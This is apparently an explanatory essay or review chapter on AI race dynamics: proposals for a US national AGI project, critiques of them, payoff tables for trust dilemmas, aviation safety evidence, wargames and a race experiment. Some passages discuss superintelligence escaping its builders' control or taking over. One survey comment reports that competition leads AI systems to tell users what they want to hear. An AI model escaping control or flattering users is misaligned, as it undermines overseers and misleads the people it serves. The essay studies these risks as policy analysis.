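Besides seeking military superiority, the coalition would offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

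Aschenbrenner used the same comparison and also wanted an alliance. He modeled it on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. He hoped that allies would contribute talent and parts of the supply chain, and would check American power.

Amodei wanted a lead mainly because he feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to dominate other countries and repress their own people. Aschenbrenner wanted one for a second reason as well, to allow more time for safety work. A coalition could use its lead for both purposes, but one formed to stay ahead of its adversaries might be reluctant to give up any of that lead for safety.

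### Why would a leader slow down?

A leader with a long lead can delay and still win, but someone has to order the delay. The assumption that someone would is the weakest step in the argument, and Aschenbrenner's own claims about military power make it harder to defend. In the 2013 model, a front runner uses its whole lead for precautions because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning by a narrow one. In the race he described, every extra month of lead adds to the winner's military advantage, so a leader that delays gives up some of that advantage even if it still finishes first.

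The six-month delay would also come at the worst time, in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when superintelligence was close but the leader did not yet have the weapons that would make it safe from its rivals. The leader might not know how far ahead it was. In The Washington Times (2024), the security analyst Edouard Harris rejected the common argument that the United States couldn't take time for safety because China would catch up. He said American work was already "being stolen on a routine basis", so there was no lead to protect.

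Even without theft, the size of a lead depends on the measure. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) warned that China could use data from its factories to gain advantages in AI even if American chip controls succeeded. A government that looks at several measures can usually find one on which it seems to be losing.

Aschenbrenner argued that the government should be in charge. He didn't trust private laboratories to use the lead for safety, because they would have to coordinate and at least some would be willing to ignore safety. He thought regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed every week. He expected a single government project to have no American competitors, and its leaders to answer to a chain of command used to making life-and-death decisions. He suggested that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

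Merging the American laboratories would solve the problem of competition between them. If three laboratories are each a month apart and all of them are two years ahead of China, none can use the two years for safety work without losing to the other two. A merged project could, but it would still be competing with China, and the people running it would have orders to win. The Commission's recommendation shows what such orders might look like. In February 2025, Axios (2025) found broad support in both American parties for outcompeting China, and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate AI.

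Aschenbrenner himself was "not confident" that a government project would be competent. He imagined a case in which its leaders see ambiguous signs that the next system might be dangerous and consider postponing training by three months. They then learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He asked what they should do but did not answer. Leaders who have believed for years that they have time to delay may find out that they are wrong only when a delay matters most.

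The country in the lead has one strong reason to be careful: a disaster would harm it too. If the evidence of danger were overwhelming, a government two years ahead would probably stop, whereas one two months ahead might carry on. This supports the claim that a lead can help. But a government might not slow down if the evidence were unclear, as Aschenbrenner expected it to be, especially if its leaders were already optimistic about the risk.

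A government could make a delay more likely by deciding on it in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could start. Staff would have protected ways to report concerns, and the project would keep checking whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people. Under such rules, officials would have to justify continuing rather than stopping. But a threshold works only if people can tell when a system has crossed it, and a government that believed it was about to lose the race could suspend its own rules.

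## The 2024 warnings against a national AGI project

Aschenbrenner's critics thought an American race for superintelligence would produce the reckless competition he wanted to avoid. Between July and December 2024, they argued that China was not clearly racing, that a US government project would give China a reason to start, and that a country organised to win would struggle to stop and be careful. Most of them accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be as powerful as he expected.

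### A forecast that could bring about the race

Gideon Futerman of Oxford University published *Against Aschenbrenner* in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had presented a government AGI project mainly as a prediction. Futerman replied that such a prediction makes the project more likely, because it persuades officials to see AI as a contest between nations. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about race rhetoric in general, and Futerman tried to explain how it influences governments.

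Futerman used securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that people would normally reject. Whether this happens doesn't depend simply on the number of deaths. Futerman imagines a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, it might well bomb the launch site.

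How governments respond to a danger also depends on whose survival they think is at stake. Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how the great powers dealt with ten issues that could threaten all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Governments sometimes acted together when they saw a danger to everyone, as with the ozone layer, but competed when each worried about its own nation. After 1945 the great powers discussed international control of atomic energy, but they feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity".

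He predicted that governments that saw AI as a question of national survival would speed up and lose interest in measures that require restraint, such as an international pause. He also doubted that the United States would use a lead to slow down, because its leaders would have to build that lead by convincing the country that falling behind meant ruin, and then convince the same people that it was safe to wait. The Manhattan Project started out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed.

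Sears's cases are weaker evidence than Futerman suggests. Nuclear weapons, unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, offered an enormous military advantage. That gave governments more reason both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate, so the talk may not have caused the refusal. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, AI is more like nuclear weapons than like those chemicals.

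Futerman's argument about money doesn't depend on those cases. If AGI costs 10 or 100 times more than Aschenbrenner estimated, only a huge government programme could pay for it. Without one, AGI would arrive much later and researchers would have more time to work on safety. To pause, governments would only have to decline to fund a programme they had not yet committed to.

### Was China racing in 2024?

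Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the Commission released its report, Garrison Lovely searched all 793 pages for evidence of this. He wrote in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

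Lovely then looked at China's public statements. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. He converted this to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, not much more than the $155 billion that one market forecast already expected for China in 2030. The plan aimed for a large industry, but nothing in it suggested growth on the scale that some forecasters think AGI could produce, with income per person more than doubling in a single year.

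China also showed signs of caution. In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party released a document that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest indication yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. In November, Xi Jinping reportedly told Joe Biden that AI was a global challenge and called for more dialogue. Lovely advised readers to be skeptical of such statements, since leaders like to appear cooperative.

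In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, Larks (2024) reposted a comment on Lovely's essay in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern added less official evidence. A fast follower copies what others have shown to work instead of trying to get there first. Gwern was struck that the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China was about to overtake the West, compared Chinese scientific culture to a mafia.

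However, a speaker quoted in the same forum thread reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists, investors and business people that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He said there were national plans to build the data centres, make the chips and supply the power. This shows an intention to keep up, which a fast follower would also have.

None of this shows what China's leaders privately wanted. One reader objected that a 2017 plan was no guide to their current thinking, because views of AGI had changed so much since then. Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. That failure is a convincing reason to doubt Helberg's statement, which needed support and had none, but it is weaker evidence about whether a secret programme existed. Lovely had written that he was not asserting that China was "definitively NOT rushing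 to build AGI", and he repeated this caveat when a later post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, raised the question again.

The evidence weakens the Commission's case more than Aschenbrenner's. He expected China to make its great effort only once its leaders understood what AGI meant, so he could be right even if they were not racing in 2024. But then it matters a great deal what would make them understand. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern thought the United States could very plausibly reach AGI first, because it is easy to win a race "when only one side is racing". The victory would show every other country that AGI was possible and roughly how to build it. Gwern asked what the winner would do with its year or two of supremacy before the others caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer adversaries a deal, but Gwern wanted advocates to explain why governments would carry out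 such a plan instead of choosing an easier stopgap.

### One American project or several

Aschenbrenner wanted to merge the American laboratories partly so that they would stop racing each other. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote that a merger would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them.

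Competition also has some good effects on safety, which a merger would remove. Rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. They also have a reason to build safer systems if customers want them and can recognise them. Hadshar and Davidson called these "races to the top" and didn't know whether they would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

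The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling its computing power, the United States might reach AGI sooner and gain a longer lead, which would give it more time to pause later. But the merger might prompt China to do the same. Suppose separate American laboratories would need four years and China would need five. If a merger saves the United States a year and China doesn't react, the lead grows from one year to two. If China also saves a year, the lead stays at one year and AGI arrives a year earlier, with less safety research done by then. If China is better at centralising and saves 18 months, the lead shrinks to six months.

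The merged project might not even be faster. Hadshar and Davidson expected more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, and thought China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Merging could either improve or weaken security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but would be a more tempting target for theft.

They also thought that even with a longer lead, a merged project might be less likely to pause in the crucial period between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, slowing down would be politically harder.

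Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralising would probably intensify the race with China and would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They held this view loosely and said they could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the government failed to regulate competition between American companies without a merger. They thought how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects. For instance, separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

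In several of the formal models, danger rises with the number of competitors, which seems to favour a merger. But those models leave out the effect Hadshar and Davidson worried about, that a merger on one side might make the other side more hostile.

### A race that nobody can win

In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), a reply to Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that there was nothing to win. His prediction was firmer than most other forecasters': if the West pursued this strategy, China almost certainly would too, and this "virtually guarantees that both sides will cut corners on safety".

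Tegmark called the result a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser. He thought an AGI race would be like this because people would probably build AGI before they knew how to control it. Predicted arrival dates for AGI had moved much closer, while control had proved harder than many researchers expected. He argued that most work on the problem trained AI systems not to say harmful things and did little about their goals.

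If Tegmark is right, a country gains nothing by racing even when its rival races, because an uncontrolled system would be just as deadly whoever built it. He therefore thought the United States and China should each ban uncontrollable AGI at home for their own sake, without waiting for a treaty. They would then have a shared interest in making other countries do the same.

But if neither side can gain, it is odd to predict that both will race. Tegmark's explanation was that leaders had not understood the danger, partly because of a well-funded campaign to persuade them that companies would learn to control AGI in time. His forecast that a race would lead to cut corners depends on leaders continuing to misjudge their own interests.

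Tegmark proposed that governments allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, and hold it to national safety standards. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. For the riskiest systems, the rules would also cover development. According to Tegmark, regulators already require the risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor to be below one in a million per year. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer a comparable guarantee.

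Readers pointed out that this definition doesn't address the problem, because people disagree about which systems they can control. One added that a harmless assistant might still help someone write the code for a dangerous system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and permit more limited ones. He had no precise rule for telling them apart and asked his critics which standards they would propose.

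Tegmark's central point was still being made in 2026. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". She acknowledges that this is hard to get across when the companies involved say they are racing and behave accordingly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Futerman made the most complete case against a national project in *The Manhattan Trap*, dated December 2024 and posted online in January 2025. They accepted two of the race advocates' assumptions instead of disputing their view of the technology, and argued that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

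The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a very sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. A state that didn't know what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

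Katzke and Futerman warned that if a US project could soon leave China defenceless, China would have reason to attack it, perhaps with conventional weapons or a cyberattack on data centres to try to keep the war limited. They saw three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might be secret, but they thought China would notice how much electricity and equipment it needed. Or China might expect to win the race, and so choose to keep racing rather than start a war.

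Under the third possibility, the United States could not count on a lead to protect safety, because a comfortable lead would invite a Chinese attack. China would hold back only if the race were close. Both sides would then put almost all their AI resources into winning, and the time that a lead was supposed to provide for safety "would be completely absent". China could also keep up by stealing the project's work, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to use force.

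This argument probably overstates how narrow the choice is. An attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war, so China might tolerate a considerable lead, or use the threat of an attack to bargain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that are behind regularly fight, but players in a game don't face the consequences. Still, Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lead that is long enough for safety work but too short or too uncertain to provoke an attack, and he gave no reason to think such a lead exists.

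**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own builder if it escaped control. The assumed sudden leap in capabilities would make such an escape more likely, because control methods that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman predicted that a race would increase this risk by encouraging states to shift resources from control research to capabilities research and to choose faster but more dangerous ways of building superintelligence.

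**Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A successful American project could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to defend, for example by making a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman compared a safe system to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. Designing such a system would require people to agree on principles that override its operators' instructions, which takes time and openness that a race doesn't allow.

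### Why the payoffs matter

Katzke and Futerman argue that the three dangers make the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people who regret a race think it is inevitable because they see it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The numbers in this table are only an illustration. Higher numbers are better.

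| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US gets 4, China gets 4 | US gets 0, China gets 3 |
| **US races** | US gets 3, China gets 0 | US gets 1, China gets 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by also holding back and 3 by racing, because even winning risks war, disaster or dictatorship. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The table therefore has two Nash equilibria: both countries hold back, or both race.

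If the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from racing. Restraint is better if *p* is more than one half. If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 4*p* + 1, which is always more than 4*p*, so racing is better however much the two sides trust each other. The dispute between advocates and critics can therefore depend entirely on the payoff for racing alone.

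Katzke and Futerman's table gives a state a value of 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This reading assumes that the first number in each cell is the column player's. With those values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

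They explain this by saying that the required level of trust falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but that isn't always true. In the illustration, suppose a joint race is a catastrophe worth −9 and a state that holds back alone gets −10. The gap has grown from 3 to 13, but the United States still needs to be more than 50% sure that China will hold back, because holding back alone still leaves it one point worse off than if it had raced too. If the payoff from racing alone falls from 3 to 1, the required probability drops to 25%. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on leaders believing that victory would be dangerous for the winner.

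Another of their examples shows why fear for humanity may not be enough to stop a government. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead despite a 10% risk of human extinction. It would stop if it could reduce China's chance below 10%, so an agreement with China could be worth having even if it did not reduce that chance to zero.

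### Could each side check on the other?

Arms control is rare even though weapons are expensive. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is because openness conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise, but what they see may help its enemies. The conflict is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose civilian and military versions look alike.

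Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general is such a technology, so they think a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They have more hope for a treaty limited to superintelligence, which no economy yet depends on. Building it would require the largest data centres, which other countries can see by satellite. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence. A country could keep its military AI in separate buildings, so inspectors would learn little about it.

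Some advocates of a treaty, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought countries must be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Katzke and Futerman expected enforcement to matter less, because in a trust dilemma a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat and restart the race. They thought the main obstacle was political will.

### Objections and replies

Leaders may not want what is good for their citizens, so a race that is bad for a country could still attract the people who would control the winning system. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, concentrated power, strengthens this objection because it harms the public but benefits whoever holds that power. A president might therefore value racing alone at 5 where most citizens would value it at 3. Companies that expect to profit could also push a government to race.

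Katzke and Futerman can reply that leaders would also die in a war or an AI takeover, and that the advocates' own case assumes states want security, not domination. Advocates who give up that assumption can no longer present the American project as purely defensive. But the second reply only answers the advocates, because the race is still a prisoner's dilemma for any leaders who do want domination.

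Inspections might also fail. A government could hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity. Developers might find ways to train powerful systems on far fewer chips, or to spread the work over many sites, and Katzke and Futerman concede that either would make control harder. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* expected small private data centres to have the necessary computing power in less than ten years, and personal computers to have it eventually. Inspectors might also struggle to tell when useful AI has become a superintelligence project, if the change is gradual.

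The critics' best answer is that inspections don't have to catch everything, because with the payoffs in the table, restraint makes sense even if there is a 40% chance that the other side is cheating. This argument helps with hidden data centres, but not if anyone can eventually build superintelligence at home. In that case, an agreement might only delay the danger, though people who work on control would value the delay.

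The two camps disagree most deeply about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought that researchers could probably learn to control it if they had a reasonable lead. Someone who agrees with him will value racing alone much more highly than Tegmark does. Another reader told Tegmark that the best choice for the United States depends on how likely AI is to take over, how bad a Chinese victory would be, and whether China would race anyway. If China is certain to race, even a high risk of takeover might not be a reason to stop.

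Tegmark replied that people who fear permanent dictatorship more than extinction should still not build something they can't control. He said both countries could develop powerful tools and keep deterring each other as they do now. His critics noted that a government might accept safety standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. A government that takes the danger seriously might want to build AGI first in a secure laboratory, to find out how dangerous it is before a rival has it. In that case, warnings would speed up the race unless they convinced leaders that the system could escape.

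### Predictions about precautions

Much of the critics' case concerns war and the concentration of power, but the table leaves those predictions out. Each prediction in the table depends on a condition.

| Critic | Condition | Predicted effect on precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Futerman | Governments treat AI as a matter of national survival | They speed up, give up on restraint and don't use a lead to slow down |
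| Tegmark | The West pursues Amodei's strategy | China races too, and both sides cut corners on safety |
| Lovely | Fear of China drives American policy | The fear serves as a justification "to cut any corner" |
| Hadshar and Davidson | The United States merges its developers | Less pressure within the West, probably more between the United States and China, and a pause becomes harder |
| Katzke and Futerman | States race to build superintelligence | Resources move from control to capabilities, and a close race leaves no time for safety |

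Aschenbrenner agreed with the last prediction for a close race, but he disagreed with Futerman, and with Hadshar and Davidson, about what a government with a long lead would do. In December 2024, nobody could yet see who was right. Katzke and Futerman wrote that the case for a race to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed American military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological advantage over China.

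## Reasons to doubt the forecasts, and the evidence on behaviour

Aschenbrenner and his critics all expected a close race to erode precautions. Other writers doubted that countries were in an AI arms race, or thought that competition could make developers more careful. Neither theory alone nor a handful of accidents chosen as warnings can settle this disagreement. Interviews in the aviation industry, a role-playing game about AI, and an online experiment offer more direct evidence on how competitors treat safety.

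### Is "arms race" the right name?

In 2019, Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge argued that describing global competition in AI as an arms race was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), which published her article, noted in its introduction to the issue that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses are probably not military. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better than an arms race.

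Scharre made the case in more detail in 2021. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which says an arms race requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast because they are competing. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the rest of the definition but not its requirement on spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Even if that figure had doubled in a year, the whole budget would have grown by less than 1%. Private companies spent far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the defence budget and said the real competition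 was over which organisations could adopt the technology successfully.

According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the competition is mainly commercial, and revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. There are so many other statistics that someone can tell almost any story about who is ahead by choosing among them.

These objections weaken the claim that an arms race was already under way, but they weaken the forecasts about safety much less, because a race to the bottom on safety requires only that competitors gain by being faster, or believe that they do. Scharre's test measures spending on weapons, so it would not detect two companies racing to build AGI without selling anything to an army. A government could also start a race in 2027 that did not show up in any 2020 budget.

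Grace doubts that people benefit from hurrying, but developers who think hurrying helps them may still drop their precautions, even if they are wrong.

### Cut corners without an arms race

Scharre himself expected military competition to make AI less safe. He called this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. He compared it to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in share prices. Financial regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator that could do the same.

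He also worried about testing. Armed forces have good reasons to want reliable equipment, but they accept more accidents than most organisations. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, almost 32% of all deaths in the forces.

Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

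The Osprey case shows that officials in a hurry will skip tests, but no rival was rushing them. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre had less evidence that competition adds to this pressure. He wrote only that competition to be first to market may have played a role in accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

Scharre argued that the slowness of military bureaucracies does not necessarily protect them from haste, because a programme can be slow overall and still rush the stage that matters. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

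The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, expected Russia and China to test AI systems less rigorously than the United States before fielding them. Officials who believe this may feel pressure to test less. Scharre wanted governments to be more open about how they test, and to stop claiming that there is an arms race.

The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) combines the same two positions. It calls the arms race narrative unsubstantiated, but argues that people are using it to justify a faster rollout of military AI. According to the report, this happens partly through a change in vocabulary, as AI companies replace established safety methods with vaguer alternatives and the level of risk considered acceptable rises. If so, precautions can erode even as the number of documents and tests described as "safety"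 grows.

### Can developers compete to be safer?

A second group of doubters accept that AI developers compete but question whether competition makes them careless. They point to customers, courts and regulators, which Askell and colleagues credited with keeping older industries careful.

Anthropic has argued that developers can compete on safety, in what it calls a "race to the top". On this view, a company that takes strict precautions and still succeeds gives customers and recruits a reason to prefer it, and rivals a reason to copy it. Anthropic's 2023 safety framework made further development conditional on having the right precautions in place, so a company eager to move ahead would have to solve its safety problems first. The argument suits Anthropic, which wants both to compete at the frontier and to have a reputation for care, but it could still be right.

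In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this topic, each developer got 3 if both were careful and 2 if both cut their precautions, while a developer that cut them alone got 4 and left its careful rival with 0. Suppose instead that customers like careful companies so much that a developer gets 2.5 if it alone is careful, and also 2.5 if it alone is careless. Being careful then gets it 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival is careful, and 2.5 instead of 2 if its rival is careless. In either case it does better by keeping its precautions, without a regulator and without having to trust anyone.

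If customers value caution less, so that being the only careful developer is worth just 1 and being the only careless one is worth 3, the developer gains nothing by being careful when its rival is careful and loses a point when its rival is careless. Competition therefore encourages caution only if the market rewards caution more than speed.

Hadshar and Davidson noted that customers must also want the extra care and be able to recognise it. A bank choosing a chatbot will notice if the chatbot leaks account details. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a developer that guards its model against foreign spies, or that would stop training if a test went badly, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

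Customers may sometimes reward less safe products. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, one expert commented anonymously that competition is a major reason why AI systems tell users whatever they want to hear to keep them talking. Another thought that race dynamics lead large developers to lobby harder against regulation. If so, regulation may not hold back a race, because the race may weaken it first.

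The survey also includes a more hopeful suggestion that developers could jointly own an insurance company, which would give each of them a financial reason to police the others. They could also use it to set minimum standards and share safety research. The survey comments are opinions and don't show how often any of this happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, and that anyone who says it has done so must show it for the setting in question.

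### Artificial intelligence in aviation

Aviation is a good place to look for either effect. Airlines compete hard and have very thin margins, so they would welcome any way to cut costs. Aviation is also more exposed to market forces than nuclear power, another industry where mistakes can kill many people.

In 2020, Will Hunt published *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a study for the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed practitioners, analysed how the aviation industry was using automation, and found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm concern for safety. His preliminary findings pointed instead to a gentle race to the top.

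Aviation companies were using AI to predict when parts would need maintenance, plan routes and support human decisions, but not to control flights. They invested in testing without being told to and were unusually open about their mistakes. Military aviation was even slower than commercial aviation to adopt automation. This counts against Scharre's worry that armed forces would be hasty, though only for aircraft and up to 2020.

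Companies have strong commercial reasons for this caution. A manufacturer whose aircraft crash may have to pay enormous fines, and can lose future orders and its reputation. A crash also makes passengers nervous about flying with any airline. The industry therefore discourages companies from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, criticism from many airlines led Airbus to retract it.

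That episode fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. One of the industries with the best safety records achieved its record partly because its members treat safety as a shared problem and compete over other things. This looks more like the cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommended than a contest between companies to be the most careful.

Regulation also explains much of what Hunt saw. He wrote in Fortune (2020) that aircraft certification rules require developers to analyse every possible input and output. Many AI models react differently to tiny changes in their input, so the number of cases to check is nearly infinite. Andy Taylor, who worked for Britain's air traffic control provider at Heathrow, wanted an AI system to flag when a plane had cleared the runway. He told Hunt that he had no requirement or guidance to cite when arguing that the system was safe.

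Companies also knew that new rules were coming and didn't want to spend heavily on a product that might not comply. Hunt saw this as a problem, because AI could make flying safer as well as cheaper, and he urged governments to write the rules faster.

The restrictions were still in place five years later. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), who interviewed experts on aviation safety and AI, report that the industry may use AI only for tasks unrelated to safety and that machine learning is banned during flight operations. Since companies weren't allowed to put AI in control of a plane, we can't tell from their behaviour how careful they would have been without the restrictions.

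Developers of general-purpose AI are in a very different position. Aviation regulators can keep a new aircraft off the market until its developer has proved it safe, but no American regulator could do that with a new AI model. An airline can fly its planes without AI in the cockpit, but an AI company that stops releasing models soon has little to sell. The forecasters thought developers would be racing for a permanent advantage over everyone else, which no airline expects to gain by automating its cockpits first.

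The Boeing 737 Max crashes are an exception to the industry's caution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* links MCAS, the flight-control system involved, to competitive pressure, but MCAS was ordinary software, so the case doesn't contradict Hunt's findings about AI. Aviation is therefore decent evidence that competitors can usually stay careful when the law requires it and failures are obvious, but it is little evidence about competitors who face neither condition.

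### Forty-three games of a race to advanced AI

Researchers can study a race to superintelligence before it happens by asking people to act one out. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the other teams are choosing. It can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

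*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the patterns that three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total and usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. AI companies arranged four of the games.

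The companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country. The bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams rarely managed to cooperate unless governments stepped in, and even after agreeing to slow down and work on safety, they often deceived each other.

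The difference between what the companies said and what they did is the most useful of these observations because it suggests where to look in real life. The number of people and computers a developer assigns to safety, and the time it allows for tests, should be better evidence of its precautions than its public statements and promises, which may not reveal much.

However, the games are weak evidence that real developers would behave this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the patterns but don't count how many companies neglected safety, so "often" could mean a third of the games or nearly all of them. The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, and otherwise relied on memory.

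The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had learned from each other's games over the years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. During play, they also had to decide how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. If a facilitator believed that racing leads to disaster, that belief could influence the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

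The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race. Players may put speed first because they think that is the point of the game, and nobody loses a job or a life if it goes badly. On the other hand, five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members are generally very interested in the risks of AI, so those players might have been more careful than a typical executive.

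In 2023, the game's designers added a set of policies for governing advanced AI that players could adopt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this feature from their analysis. Comparing those games with the earlier ones might have shown whether better rules make companies more careful, which would be more informative than seeing companies race in a game with few rules.

### An experiment on falling behind

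Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how volunteers behave in a simple race based on the model by Han and colleagues. They recruited the volunteers online and paired them. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps.

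The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little in each round, and an unsafe choice always earned 1.4 units more than a safe one.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of a setback.

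Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the two groups were unsafe almost equally often, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices.

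The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players weren't behaving as the original model predicted. According to their statistics, players in this group were unsafe somewhat more often than the others, though one caption in the paper has the opposite result.

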